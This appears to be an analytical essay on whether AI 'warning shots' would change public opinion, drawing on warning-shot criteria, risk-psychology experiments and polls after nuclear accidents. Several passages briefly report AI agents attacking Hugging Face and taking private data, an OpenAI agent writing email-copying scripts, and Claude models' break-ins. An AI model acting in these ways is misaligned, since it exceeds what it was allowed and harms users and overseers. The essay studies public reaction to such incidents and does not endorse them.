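Elmore's own warning shot was ChatGPT. She knew enough linguistics and computer science to have firm ideas about what a machine would need to hold a conversation, and when she saw one do it, she concluded that AI smarter than people would arrive in her lifetime. Months later she had left her job and started the campaign. Millions of other people used the same program for tasks such as homework and did not react as she did. She compares her earlier beliefs to a row of dominoes that needed only one push, and says a warning shot's effect will be directly proportional to the work done beforehand.

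Researchers could test Elmore's claim that preparation matters by showing the same report of an AI accident to people who already know the argument about loss of control and to people who have never heard it. If she is right, the first group should move much further towards wanting limits on AI, provided they didn't already strongly support them. If the second group moved just as far, preparation would matter less than she thinks. Soares's claim is about governments, and it would be contradicted if a country adopted a binding limit on AI development mainly because of an accident, even though few of its officials had been worried beforehand.

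### Eight conditions for a warning shot to work

Researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more advanced AI have listed eight conditions that an event should meet to bring about effective limits. They applied these conditions to pandemics, military systems and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concluded that a successful warning shot may well never come.

Some AI-risk researchers think an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, would shock everyone but still fail as a warning shot. Investigators have never settled where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped design a virus would be even harder. Governments would also want to use AI to fight the disease. Images of armed robots would be frightening, but people who see robots destroyed in place of soldiers may ask for more robots.

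The verdicts in the right-hand column are this report's, based on the researchers' conditions. The researchers did not grade the Hugging Face attack themselves.

| Condition | What it requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Met |
| Timely | It comes early enough for a response to work | Unclear: OpenAI could still shut the agents down, but Amodei thought a far more dangerous swarm possible within 6 to 12 months |
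| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Not met: ChatGPT kept working, and the agents took only limited private data |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough for people to share a moment | Partly met: the attack took three days, but the news came out over six weeks |
| Unexpected | It falls well outside what the audience thought plausible | Probably met for the public, less so for specialists |
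| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Met: OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Unclear: two European leaders called for compulsory testing, while President Trump refused to slow down |
| Response available | Someone influential has a workable policy ready | Partly met: compulsory testing had prominent supporters by September |

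The July 2026 Hugging Face incident fell short most clearly on visceral impact, and two older cyberattacks suggest that this matters a good deal. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. Hardly anyone outside the security profession remembers it, though it was a sophisticated attack on physical equipment. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol across the south-east, and the White House got involved. The Hugging Face incident caused no similar disruption, and most people have no reason to visit the site.

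The computer failures of November 2026 affected everyday life, unlike the July attack, and people suspected AI until investigators and the companies found ordinary causes. The researchers' definition of attribution requires only that people believe AI was responsible. A mistaken belief could therefore provoke a strong response, which could end once the belief was corrected.

A forecaster who does expect warning shots can still expect little from them. One such forecaster put the chance of at least one at 75%. There was then a 50% chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan would turn a disastrous future into a good one:

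*0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0066, or about 0.7%*

The forecaster called the numbers very rough, and the answer depends heavily on the last one. If that number were 50% instead of 5%, the answer would be nearly 7%.

### Why there may be no fire alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that people would keep hesitating however strong the signs became that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. AGI usually means AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. His argument starts from an experiment on how people react to smoke.

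In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, the experimenters released white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room, according to the online textbook of CNM, a college in New Mexico. By Yudkowsky's account, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors playing calm. Of eight groups of three real participants, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

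If each person in a group of three had been as likely to respond as a student alone (75%), at least one would have responded in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone responded in only three of the eight groups (38%). The sample is small, but the gap is very wide.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while checking how the others react, and sees only people acting calm. He argues that a fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The alarm works, he says, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false.

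He believes AI will never provide such a moment, because people will be able to dispute every sign. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Experts are no better placed to warn people. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

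Yudkowsky also suggests a test for people who think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years but feel too uncertain to act. They should imagine that everyone else gives the same figure and agrees on what to do. The evidence is the same in that case, so if acting would feel easy, embarrassment was holding them back rather than doubt.

Yudkowsky predicted that no sign short of a working AGI would be clear enough for everyone to agree on. So far that has held, since the president of the United States still considers fears about AI overblown. Yudkowsky was less accurate when he predicted that the heads of major AI laboratories would go on ridiculing talk of catastrophe almost to the end. By September 2026 the head of Anthropic was warning that AI agents could take over the internet, and OpenAI had called its own accident a warning shot. People in the industry can now voice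 fear without embarrassment, but there is still no agreement on what the signs mean.

Grace (2021) accepts that fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious, but thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm sat and waited for someone to tell them what to do. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store had been in its restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace isn't sure how well the evidence supports that explanation. Much of her other evidence is tweets about people ignoring alarms, which show that this happens but not how often.

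She suspects that alarms work mostly in more ordinary ways. They wake people, they make an unbearable noise, and in schools and dormitories they mean that someone in authority wants everyone outside. They also give a nervous person a reason to cite other than her own fear. Each of these effects can help gradually, so alarms can be useful without a single moment when everyone becomes free to act.

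In Grace's experience, people who smell smoke do respond. One asks whether anyone else can smell it, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. She thinks worry about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew in much the same way, starting with a few people who risked embarrassment. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Grace grants that the process isn't obviously enough to deal with the problem of AI.

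Later research on bystanders gives her some support. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. But a fight is easy to recognize, and the warning signs of AI are more like the smoke, which the students could tell themselves was steam.

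Grace also notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards a different explanation of their result, that people who see others relaxed may fail to recognise the danger rather than hide their fear. If people are hiding their fear of AI, an anonymous poll should show far more worry than they express in conversation. People reassured by the calm of others would report little worry in the poll too, and permission to panic would not affect them.

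Grace adds that people had to build fire alarms and decide in advance that the sound means everyone should leave. Governments and companies could do the same for AI by agreeing now which events would trigger which responses. Nobody looks frightened for writing such a rule years ahead, or for later acting because the rule requires it.

### Concern without a disaster

Worry about AI may spread without a catastrophe. A writer who has followed the debate for more than 15 years argued in August 2026 that nobody needs to hope for a disaster, because concern had grown throughout that time, and very fast since the start of 2026. The writer argued that most people who seem indifferent aren't paying attention or don't understand the situation, and that both can change without anyone dying. Public statements by experts can help, and so can less harmful incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Job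 losses from AI could turn voters against it even if no system ever escaped control.

The writer thinks comparisons with other dangers are misleading, because politicians could usually wait safely for the first disaster, which would hurt other people, and act afterwards. A single AI accident might kill everyone, politicians included, so the writer says those who understand this should treat it like the threat of war. The writer also makes a moral argument against waiting, asking readers to imagine telling the public that experts knew of the danger but thought people too stupid to understand it until some of them had died.

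The writer's main example, nuclear weapons, is a poor one. Governments grasped the power of the bomb before anyone had exploded one, but they responded by racing to build it. The United States and the Soviet Union endorsed complete nuclear disarmament only after the war, when Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown everybody what the bomb did. A government that becomes convinced of AI's power without seeing it do harm may likewise decide that it needs more AI.

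One reader replied that logic changes people's minds less than the argument assumes. In this reader's view, most people's beliefs are largely emotional and change when something visceral happens. People find it hard to learn from history and even harder to learn from abstract predictions. The reader also thought that a detailed story about how AI might go wrong, a short film about killer drones or even a video game might have the same effect as a real accident.

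Polls from the first half of 2026 are a fair test of the writer's claim, because the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Claude models became public only from mid-July and so cannot explain any rise in concern between January and June. If concern climbed steeply in those months, attention and explanation may be enough to raise it. If concern stayed flat until July and then jumped, it took an incident to raise it. Testing the reader's amendment requires an experiment in which some people get the bare argument, others get a vivid story that makes the same argument, and others get a report of a real incident. If only the real incident changed minds, both the writer and the reader would be wrong.

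## Experiments on how people learn about rare dangers

Psychologists were studying how people react to rare dangers long before chatbots existed. Participants gambled for small sums, planned for imaginary hurricanes, and rated invented news about a nuclear power plant. None of the experiments in this section involved AI, and most used students or small groups of volunteers, so they are better evidence about how people learn than about how many people in a country will change their minds.

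*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) distinguishes between learning about a risk from descriptions, whether read or heard, and learning from one's own experience. It applies this distinction to large dangers such as pandemics and cyberwarfare. Someone who has had three years of harmless conversations with a chatbot and has also heard a scientist's warning has learned in both ways.

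### Learning from experience and from description

People can make opposite choices depending on whether they read the odds or learn them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the prizes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press drew one result from a hidden gamble. These students could press as often as they liked before choosing one button to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so only 25 people in each group answered any one problem.

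Four of the problems offered a gamble or a certain result:

| The gamble | The certain alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 points | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 points | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 points | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 points | Lose 3 points | 72% | 44% |

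The problem in the top row most closely resembles a rare danger. Most students who had read that there was a 10% chance of a large loss paid the small, certain cost to avoid it, while most who had learned the odds by pressing buttons took the risk. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

People who read the odds tend to choose as if a small probability were larger than it is, while people who learn from experience tend to choose as if it were smaller. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built the first pattern into prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. The study therefore suggests that the chatbot user's experience could lead her to give the danger too little weight, and that the scientist's warning, instead of correcting this, could lead her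 to give it too much.

Hertwig and colleagues use a vaccine as their example. Parents who look up the side effects of a combined childhood vaccine learn that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also given the vaccine many times, almost always without trouble. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure from it. The parents and the doctor may disagree about the vaccine even though both have the facts right.

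### Why most people never meet the rare event

Much of the difference arises because people sample so little. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. When one button had a 10% chance of giving 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw that result. Across the problems, 78% of students saw the rare result less often than expected from its true probability.

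The same thing happens with a danger. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening on each trial, and each person has 20 trials. The chance of seeing no accident is:

*0.99²⁰ = 0.82*

If an accident happens in 1% of trials and 1,000 people each see 20 trials, about 820 of them will never see the accident. The other 180 will see it at least once, which makes it look at least five times as common as it is. The average rate seen across all 1,000 people is still about 1%. But each person counts once in an election or opinion poll, so a majority can be too relaxed about the risk even when the public's combined experience is accurate.

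A user who asks a chatbot one question a week for three years gets about 156 answers. If the chatbot made a serious mistake in 1% of its answers, she would have a 21% chance of never receiving one. If it made a serious mistake in 0.1% of its answers, the chance would be 86%.

The students worked alone, but members of the public talk to each other and read the news. If 50 people with 20 trials each share what they saw, the chance that none of them has seen an accident that has a 1% chance of happening on each trial falls to about one in 23,000. News reports can therefore correct the effect of small samples for harms that strike individual users, such as dangerous medical advice. Sharing experiences helps much less with loss of control, because even millions of users have experience only with today's systems, and the warning is about later ones.

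The outcomes the students happened to see strongly affected their choices. In the problem with the 10% chance of losing 32 points, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. People can give a rare event a lot of weight once they have seen it, so the finding is not simply that they ignore small risks.

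Recent results also seemed to matter more than early ones. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's sequence of draws in half and tried to predict the final choice from each half. The later draws predicted 75% of choices and the earlier ones 59%. If news worked the same way, an AI accident would lose some of its influence as uneventful months passed.

### How well the finding has held up

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 datasets from experiments in which people sampled outcomes before choosing. The data included 45,239 choices by 4,400 people who learned from experience and 31,353 choices by 2,208 people who learned from description. The two groups chose differently, but the gap was smaller than in the Haifa study, averaging 9.7 percentage points on a simple measure and 13.4 on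 one based on prospect theory.

When people chose between a gamble and a certain result, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were gambles, the gap almost disappeared on the simple measure. It shrank as people worked through more problems. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference.

When people chose when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. The pooled data confirm that people stop early, with a median of 20 draws, but researchers disagree about whether this explains the whole gap. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports that the psychologists Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that it does. In their view, the gap arises because people have not seen rare events often enough, not because they neglect rare events they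 know about.

Wulff and colleagues looked for people whose samples happened to match the true odds closely. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such cases, though these problems supplied only 690 choices from a very large pool. In experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error, the gap averaged 14.8 points and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. Some of these designs had their own problems, such as making people draw 100 times when they would have stopped much sooner. Of 21 studies of recency, ten found that late draws counted for more, nine found no difference and two found that early draws did.

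Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues ran two reanalyses and three new experiments for *The reversed description-experience gap*. Once they corrected for what people had sampled, they found the opposite gap, with people giving rare events more weight when learning from experience than from description. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of problems, because their work supplied many of the pool's choices between two gambles, where the ordinary gap is weakest. The effect of small samples is the most certain part of the finding, because it follows from arithmetic and both sides accept it. Whether people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen remains open.

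The chatbot user has both heard a warning and gained experience, and experiments that combine the two suggest that experience can quickly outweigh the warning. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between losing 1 point for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 points. At first they preferred the certain loss, as prospect theory predicts. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they preferred the gamble, although the description had not changed.

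All these experiments record choices, and the researchers infer from them how much weight people seem to give a rare event. A student who presses the risky button may know that she could lose 32 points, so the results don't directly show how quiet years affect people's belief in a danger or their worry about it. The stakes were also tiny (in Haifa a point was worth two cents), and the rarest event there had a probability of 2.5%. The public, in deciding about AI, faces a harm that nobody has experienced and whose odds nobody can state.

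### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Engineers see it as a sign of a problem they still have time to fix, but other people often conclude that nothing is wrong.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, failure, or a near-miss in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager who failed. The NASA participants made this mistake too, despite their professional experience with dangerous projects.

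In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish felt risk, which is how dangerous a situation feels, from calculated risk, which is the probability a person would give if asked. Their analysis suggests that the near miss lowered felt risk without necessarily lowering calculated risk. An AI near miss might likewise make people less worried and less inclined to act, even if their stated estimate of the danger stayed the same. Pollsters who asked only how likely the harm was would miss this change.

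The pattern held for natural disasters too. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) studied members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. Newswise reported that participants who had experienced a near miss chose less flood insurance than those who hadn't, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate when a hurricane threatened. The specialists behaved like everybody else, which suggests that better education about risk may not be enough to prevent this.

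### "It held" and "it almost failed"

The facts of a near miss often fit two readings. If a hurricane turns away at the last moment, a resident can conclude that her town is safer than people said, or that her house would have flooded if the wind had shifted slightly. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable near miss.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested how people's interpretation of a near miss affects their later decisions in three settings: evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants ranged from laypeople to experts in the hazard. Those who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as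 a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

A concrete detail about harm often determines whether people read a near miss as reassurance or as a warning. Dillon explains that a near miss with no damage leaves people with a memory of safety, while one that shows what the damage could have been reminds them that they are vulnerable. She thinks this changes how bad people expect the consequences to be more than how likely they think the event is. A later hurricane experiment found that optimism also plays a part. People who heard of an earlier escape without damage became more optimistic in general, which helped to explain why they took fewer precautions. Their willingness to take risks had not changed.

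The alarming reading also has limits. It leads to more precautions than the reassuring reading, but the reassuring reading makes people less careful than they were before. A risk-communication consultant who reviewed this work concluded that people who hear about a narrow escape take roughly as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss. If that is right, describing an AI incident as a close call may only prevent it from making people complacent, which is much less than supporters of warning shots hope for.

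The email-copying scripts that an OpenAI agent wrote but never ran were close to a pure near miss. Readers will probably feel safer if they think the safeguards worked, but not if they think nothing in particular stopped the agent. The July attack on Hugging Face fits the research less well because it did real damage. Tinsley and colleagues also define near misses as good outcomes that depend on chance, and they exclude last-minute rescues. OpenAI ended the attack by shutting down its tests, so people could credit the company rather than luck.

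A near miss can reasonably reassure people who don't know how often near misses lead to disasters. A safety engineer who knows from long records that one lapse in a hundred ends in an explosion should treat every additional lapse as bad news. But someone without such records learns from a harmless lapse both that lapses happen and that this one did no harm. After a hundred harmless lapses, she has some grounds for thinking that they rarely lead to anything worse. Nobody has a record showing how many AI near misses to expect for each disaster.

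There is less field evidence on near misses, and it is harder to interpret. Researchers surveyed Florida households as Hurricane Dorian approached in 2019, then surveyed 255 of them again after the storm had missed the state. People were less worried about flooding in the second survey. That may be complacency, but anyone would worry less once a hurricane had gone. A clearer test would compare their preparations for the next storm with those of similar people whom Dorian had never threatened.

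In most near-miss experiments, everyone gets the same short account of an imagined situation and soon afterwards says what they would do. After a real AI incident, the company, its critics and the victim all offer their own accounts, and people choose which to read. The experiments are good evidence that the account affects people's decisions, but they can't show which account most people will believe.

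### False alarms

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the predicted harm. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, people stop listening after repeated false alarms. Whether people really respond this way matters to those who warn about AI. False alarms are also hard to distinguish from near misses. A meteorologist considers a hurricane that changes course a near miss, but a family that evacuated may consider it a false alarm.

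In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. Participants decided, over a series of imaginary nights, whether to pay to salt a town's roads. If they didn't and the roads froze, they paid a large penalty. They received advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights when the roads didn't freeze.

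Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, which supports the fable. Very low rates did too, presumably because a program that seldom gives a needless warning will miss some freezing nights. Between these extremes, modestly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both. People who could see that a warning meant, say, a 30% chance of freezing had less reason to feel deceived when the night stayed warm.

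Players in the experiment found out each morning whether the advice had been right, but people warned that AI may escape control within 20 years won't get such feedback for a long time. The players also knew that freezing nights happen. A public that doubts whether the danger exists may react more strongly to a failed warning than the players did.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. After accounting for other differences between the storms and the places struck, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a common measure of how much areas typically differ, deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

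These effects are large and concern actual deaths rather than questionnaire answers. But the two economists did not observe whether anyone ignored a siren. Areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and the economists could adjust only for the differences they measured. The study gives good reason to take the fable seriously, but it does not show how much of the difference in deaths comes from lost trust.

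Hurricanes provide contrary evidence. In 1996 many people in South Carolina left home ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that season. According to Dillon, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter examined whether the needless evacuation had made people less willing to leave again. They found no such effect, and it played only a minor part in decisions about Fran.

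One possible reason is that residents could see where Bertha had gone. When a storm wrecks houses in the next state, even the people it missed can see that the warning was sensible. When no tornado follows a tornado warning, people have much less evidence of that. Most warnings about AI resemble the tornado warning, because if a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen by a certain date, it hasn't struck somewhere else instead.

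The number of earlier false alarms may also matter. Bertha was a single false alarm, while tornado warnings fail repeatedly in the same places. This evidence suggests that people who make one wrong prediction about AI may keep most of their audience, but could lose much of it after years of wrong predictions. Evacuation also differs from most responses to an AI warning because an individual family has to act at its own expense. Telling a pollster that one supports safety tests requires no sacrifice, so false alarms could make people less willing to make sacrifices well before they reduced support for a law.

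### Whether bad news outweighs good news

Most people cannot inspect an AI system themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust companies and regulators. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He drew on a study in which 103 college students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their homes. Some items were meant to raise trust in the plant's managers and others to lower it, and the students rated how strongly each would affect their trust.

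The students said that bad news, such as an accident or a cover-up, would greatly reduce their trust, while most good news, such as careful staff training, would raise it only a little. They did give considerable weight to one piece of good news, that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had the legal power to shut the plant down.

Slovic begins his explanation by noting that bad news usually comes as an event with a date and a place, while good news often doesn't. He asked how many positive events a nuclear plant produces when it runs safely for a day. The same question applies to a chatbot that answers millions of questions in a day without trouble. Nobody reports on such a day, and it is hard to identify an event to report.

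This seems to conflict with the gambling experiments, in which uneventful experience made people bolder, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Slovic's students rated how a piece of news would affect their trust in managers, while the gamblers chose whether to take a risk themselves. A person could lose all trust in OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and still use ChatGPT every day because it has never harmed her.

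Part of the difference Slovic found may come from the size of the events rather than whether they were good or bad, since a serious accident is a bigger event than a year of good staff training. Mathew White and Richard Eiser addressed this kind of problem in 2005, in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*. They found that the greater effect of bad news on trust depended on how specific the information was and how dangerous the technology could be.

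How people respond to good and bad news also depends on their existing opinions. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food for *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, published in 2004. Overall, bad news affected trust more than good news did, as in Slovic's study. But most people in Britain already disliked genetically modified food, so bad news may have seemed stronger mainly because it matched their views. People with clear views for or against the food interpreted the events to fit what they already thought. Among people in the middle, bad news still affected trust more than good news did.

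Those results come from one country and one technology, and the participants reported how news would affect their trust rather than showing a change in it. If people respond to news about AI in the same way, a visible incident will have the most effect on the views of those without a firm opinion. People who already fear AI will say they expected it, and enthusiasts will find a reason to discount it. The effect on a national poll then depends on how many people are undecided when the incident happens, and that number is likely to shrink with each incident that makes the news.

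## What accidents did to opinion about other dangers

Nuclear power has one of the longest records of public opinion before and after accidents. American pollsters had been asking about it for several years when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, and they were still asking after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011. Unlike experiments with invented news, these polls measured reactions to real events, but so much else happened between polls that an accident's effect is often hard to isolate.

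### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) lists 35 years of answers to the question of whether the United States should build more nuclear plants. These are some of them:

| Date of poll | Favour | Oppose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61% | 22% | |
| 5 April 1979 | 52% | 42% | A week after Three Mile Island |
| 15 April 1979 | 44% | 43% | |
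| May 1979 | 52% | 42% | |
| November 1980 | 47% | 47% | |
| April 1983 | 27% | 65% | |
| January 1985 | 26% | 67% | |
| 30 April 1986 | 28% | 68% | Four days after Chernobyl |
| 19 May 1986 | 19% | 78% | |
| March 1990 | 22% | 76% | |
| June 2005 | 34% | 64% | |
| July 2008 | 44% | 53% | |
| April 2011 | 33% | 64% | A month after Fukushima |

Support had fallen by nine points between 1976 and the week after Three Mile Island, but nearly three years separate the two polls. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, uses a baseline closer to the accident, from the pollster Harris. Supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by one point shortly after it. Their lead grew back to 19 points by August as the story left the headlines. It disappeared for a while in the autumn,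 around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. Opponents had then made a net gain of seven percentage points in the nine months since the accident.

The review suggests two reasons for this fairly mild reaction. First, opinion had already begun to turn before the accident. In October 1978 a Harris poll found for the first time that a clear majority, 56% to 35%, opposed a nuclear plant in their own community, and the accident barely changed that figure. Second, the accident was ambiguous. Some people noted that nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. People tended to choose the reading that suited their earlier view of nuclear power. Psychologists later found the same two readings in experiments on near misses.

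The largest fall in the table, from 47% to 27%, came between 1980 and 1983, when there was no major reactor accident. Harris conducted or helped with the polls up to 1980 but not the later ones, so a change of method may explain part of the fall. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that the sociologist Eugene Rosa, who analysed 26 years of polls, also found that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s. According to the magazine, he linked much of this growth to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe and thought that Chernobyl had little effect.

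Rosa's own account, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, gives Chernobyl more weight. He wrote that Three Mile Island made a supportive public ambivalent, and that Chernobyl then "crystallized" the opposition of a vast majority. The table gives some support to both accounts. Two thirds of Americans already opposed new plants before Chernobyl, and the first poll afterward, taken two days after the news broke, showed no change. Within three more weeks opposition had risen by ten points, and almost four years later it was still at 76%. Chernobyl therefore seems to have strengthened an existing majority.

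### Fukushima and the choice of baseline

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Later that month Pew Research Center's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Rises Amid Japanese Crisis* put American support for more nuclear power at 39%, down from 47% the previous October. ABC News/Washington Post polling showed a fall of 11 points, though its previous poll was almost three years old. Both falls took support back to roughly its level in 2005, when there had been no recent disaster.

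Gallup had the best baseline, because it finished its annual survey on 6 March, five days before the tsunami. In that survey 57% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy for electricity, and Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) reported the same figure the following March. The figure had been 62% in 2010, according to Gallup's *Disaster in Japan Raises Nuclear Concerns*. The whole five-point fall between 2010 and 2012 therefore came before the accident, though anyone who compared only those two years would probably have blamed Fukushima.

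The same problem affects a Yale University comparison in which support for new plants fell six points between 2010 and May 2011 (Live Science, *Fukushima Disaster Chilled Opinions on Nuclear Power*). Gallup's result doesn't rule out an effect of Fukushima in the United States, because support could have fallen and recovered within the year, and people may accept existing plants while opposing new ones.

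Nuclear accidents raised people's worry more than they changed beliefs about whether plants were safe. Days after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they were more concerned about a nuclear disaster at home. Later that month, a clear majority still called American plants safe, almost the same share as the 56% who had called nuclear plants safe in 2009. After Three Mile Island, the share of people who thought nuclear plants were "not so safe" was only two points higher than six months earlier.

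Asking people whether an accident changed their minds can be misleading. After Three Mile Island, 42% of Americans said it had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, and an equal share said it had made no difference. Opponents' net gain in the Harris polls was only one sixth as large. The two figures can both be right, because a supporter can become less enthusiastic without changing sides, and a lifelong opponent can say the accident made her more opposed. Polls that ask whether the Hugging Face attack made people more worried about AI will have the same problem.

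In April 2011, 73% of American women opposed new nuclear plants, compared with 53% of men. Those figures don't show who had changed their minds. But Gallup's first poll after the tsunami found opinion split by sex and politics much as it had been in earlier polls, so the Fukushima accident does not seem to have created new divisions.

### Following the same people

Panel studies survey the same people more than once, so researchers can see how individuals change. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland a few months before Fukushima, just after it and half a year later. The accident reduced their acceptance of nuclear power. Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, used another panel to study former supporters who had become opponents or undecided.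 Their second survey came about 20 months after the accident, so at least some of the changes they studied were not just immediate reactions to the news.

Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*, used a larger panel from Germany, a long-running household survey that had interviewed about half its 2011 respondents before the accident and the rest after it. They also compared each person's answer with the one from 2010. The share of Germans who were "very concerned" about environmental protection rose by six to seven percentage points from about 28%.

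That concern began to fall after about six weeks, and fell sharply after 30 May, when the government announced that it would close every nuclear plant by 2022. The later fall of eight to nine points cancelled the rise, and by 2012 the researchers found no remaining effect. Women, Green supporters and people living near the oldest reactors were the most relieved. Goebel and colleagues concluded that the government's decision had reassured people.

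Fading news coverage could also explain why concern fell after Fukushima in 2011. To test this, the researchers looked at Chernobyl in the same survey. Concern rose by 10 to 12 points in 1986 and was still 4 to 10 points above its old level from 1987 to 1989. Coverage in a leading German newspaper declined at almost the same speed after both disasters, but Germany did not decide to close its reactors in 1986, as it had in 2011. Fading coverage is therefore less likely to explain the whole fall in 2011. The comparison is not conclusive, because Chernobyl's fallout reached German fields and playgrounds and gave people a reason to stay worried that Fukushima did not. The survey question also asked about the environment in general, so it is only a rough guide to what Germans thought of nuclear power.

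### One accident, many reactions

Fukushima's effect on opinion varied greatly between countries. Poortinga and colleagues (2013) found that support and trust collapsed in Japan, while British attitudes stayed "remarkably robust". GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), a poll of 23 countries in the summer after the accident, found little effect in Britain or the United States. But opposition to new plants had grown significantly in most of the countries GlobeScan had tracked since 2005. It found the biggest effect in Germany, more than 5,000 miles from the accident.

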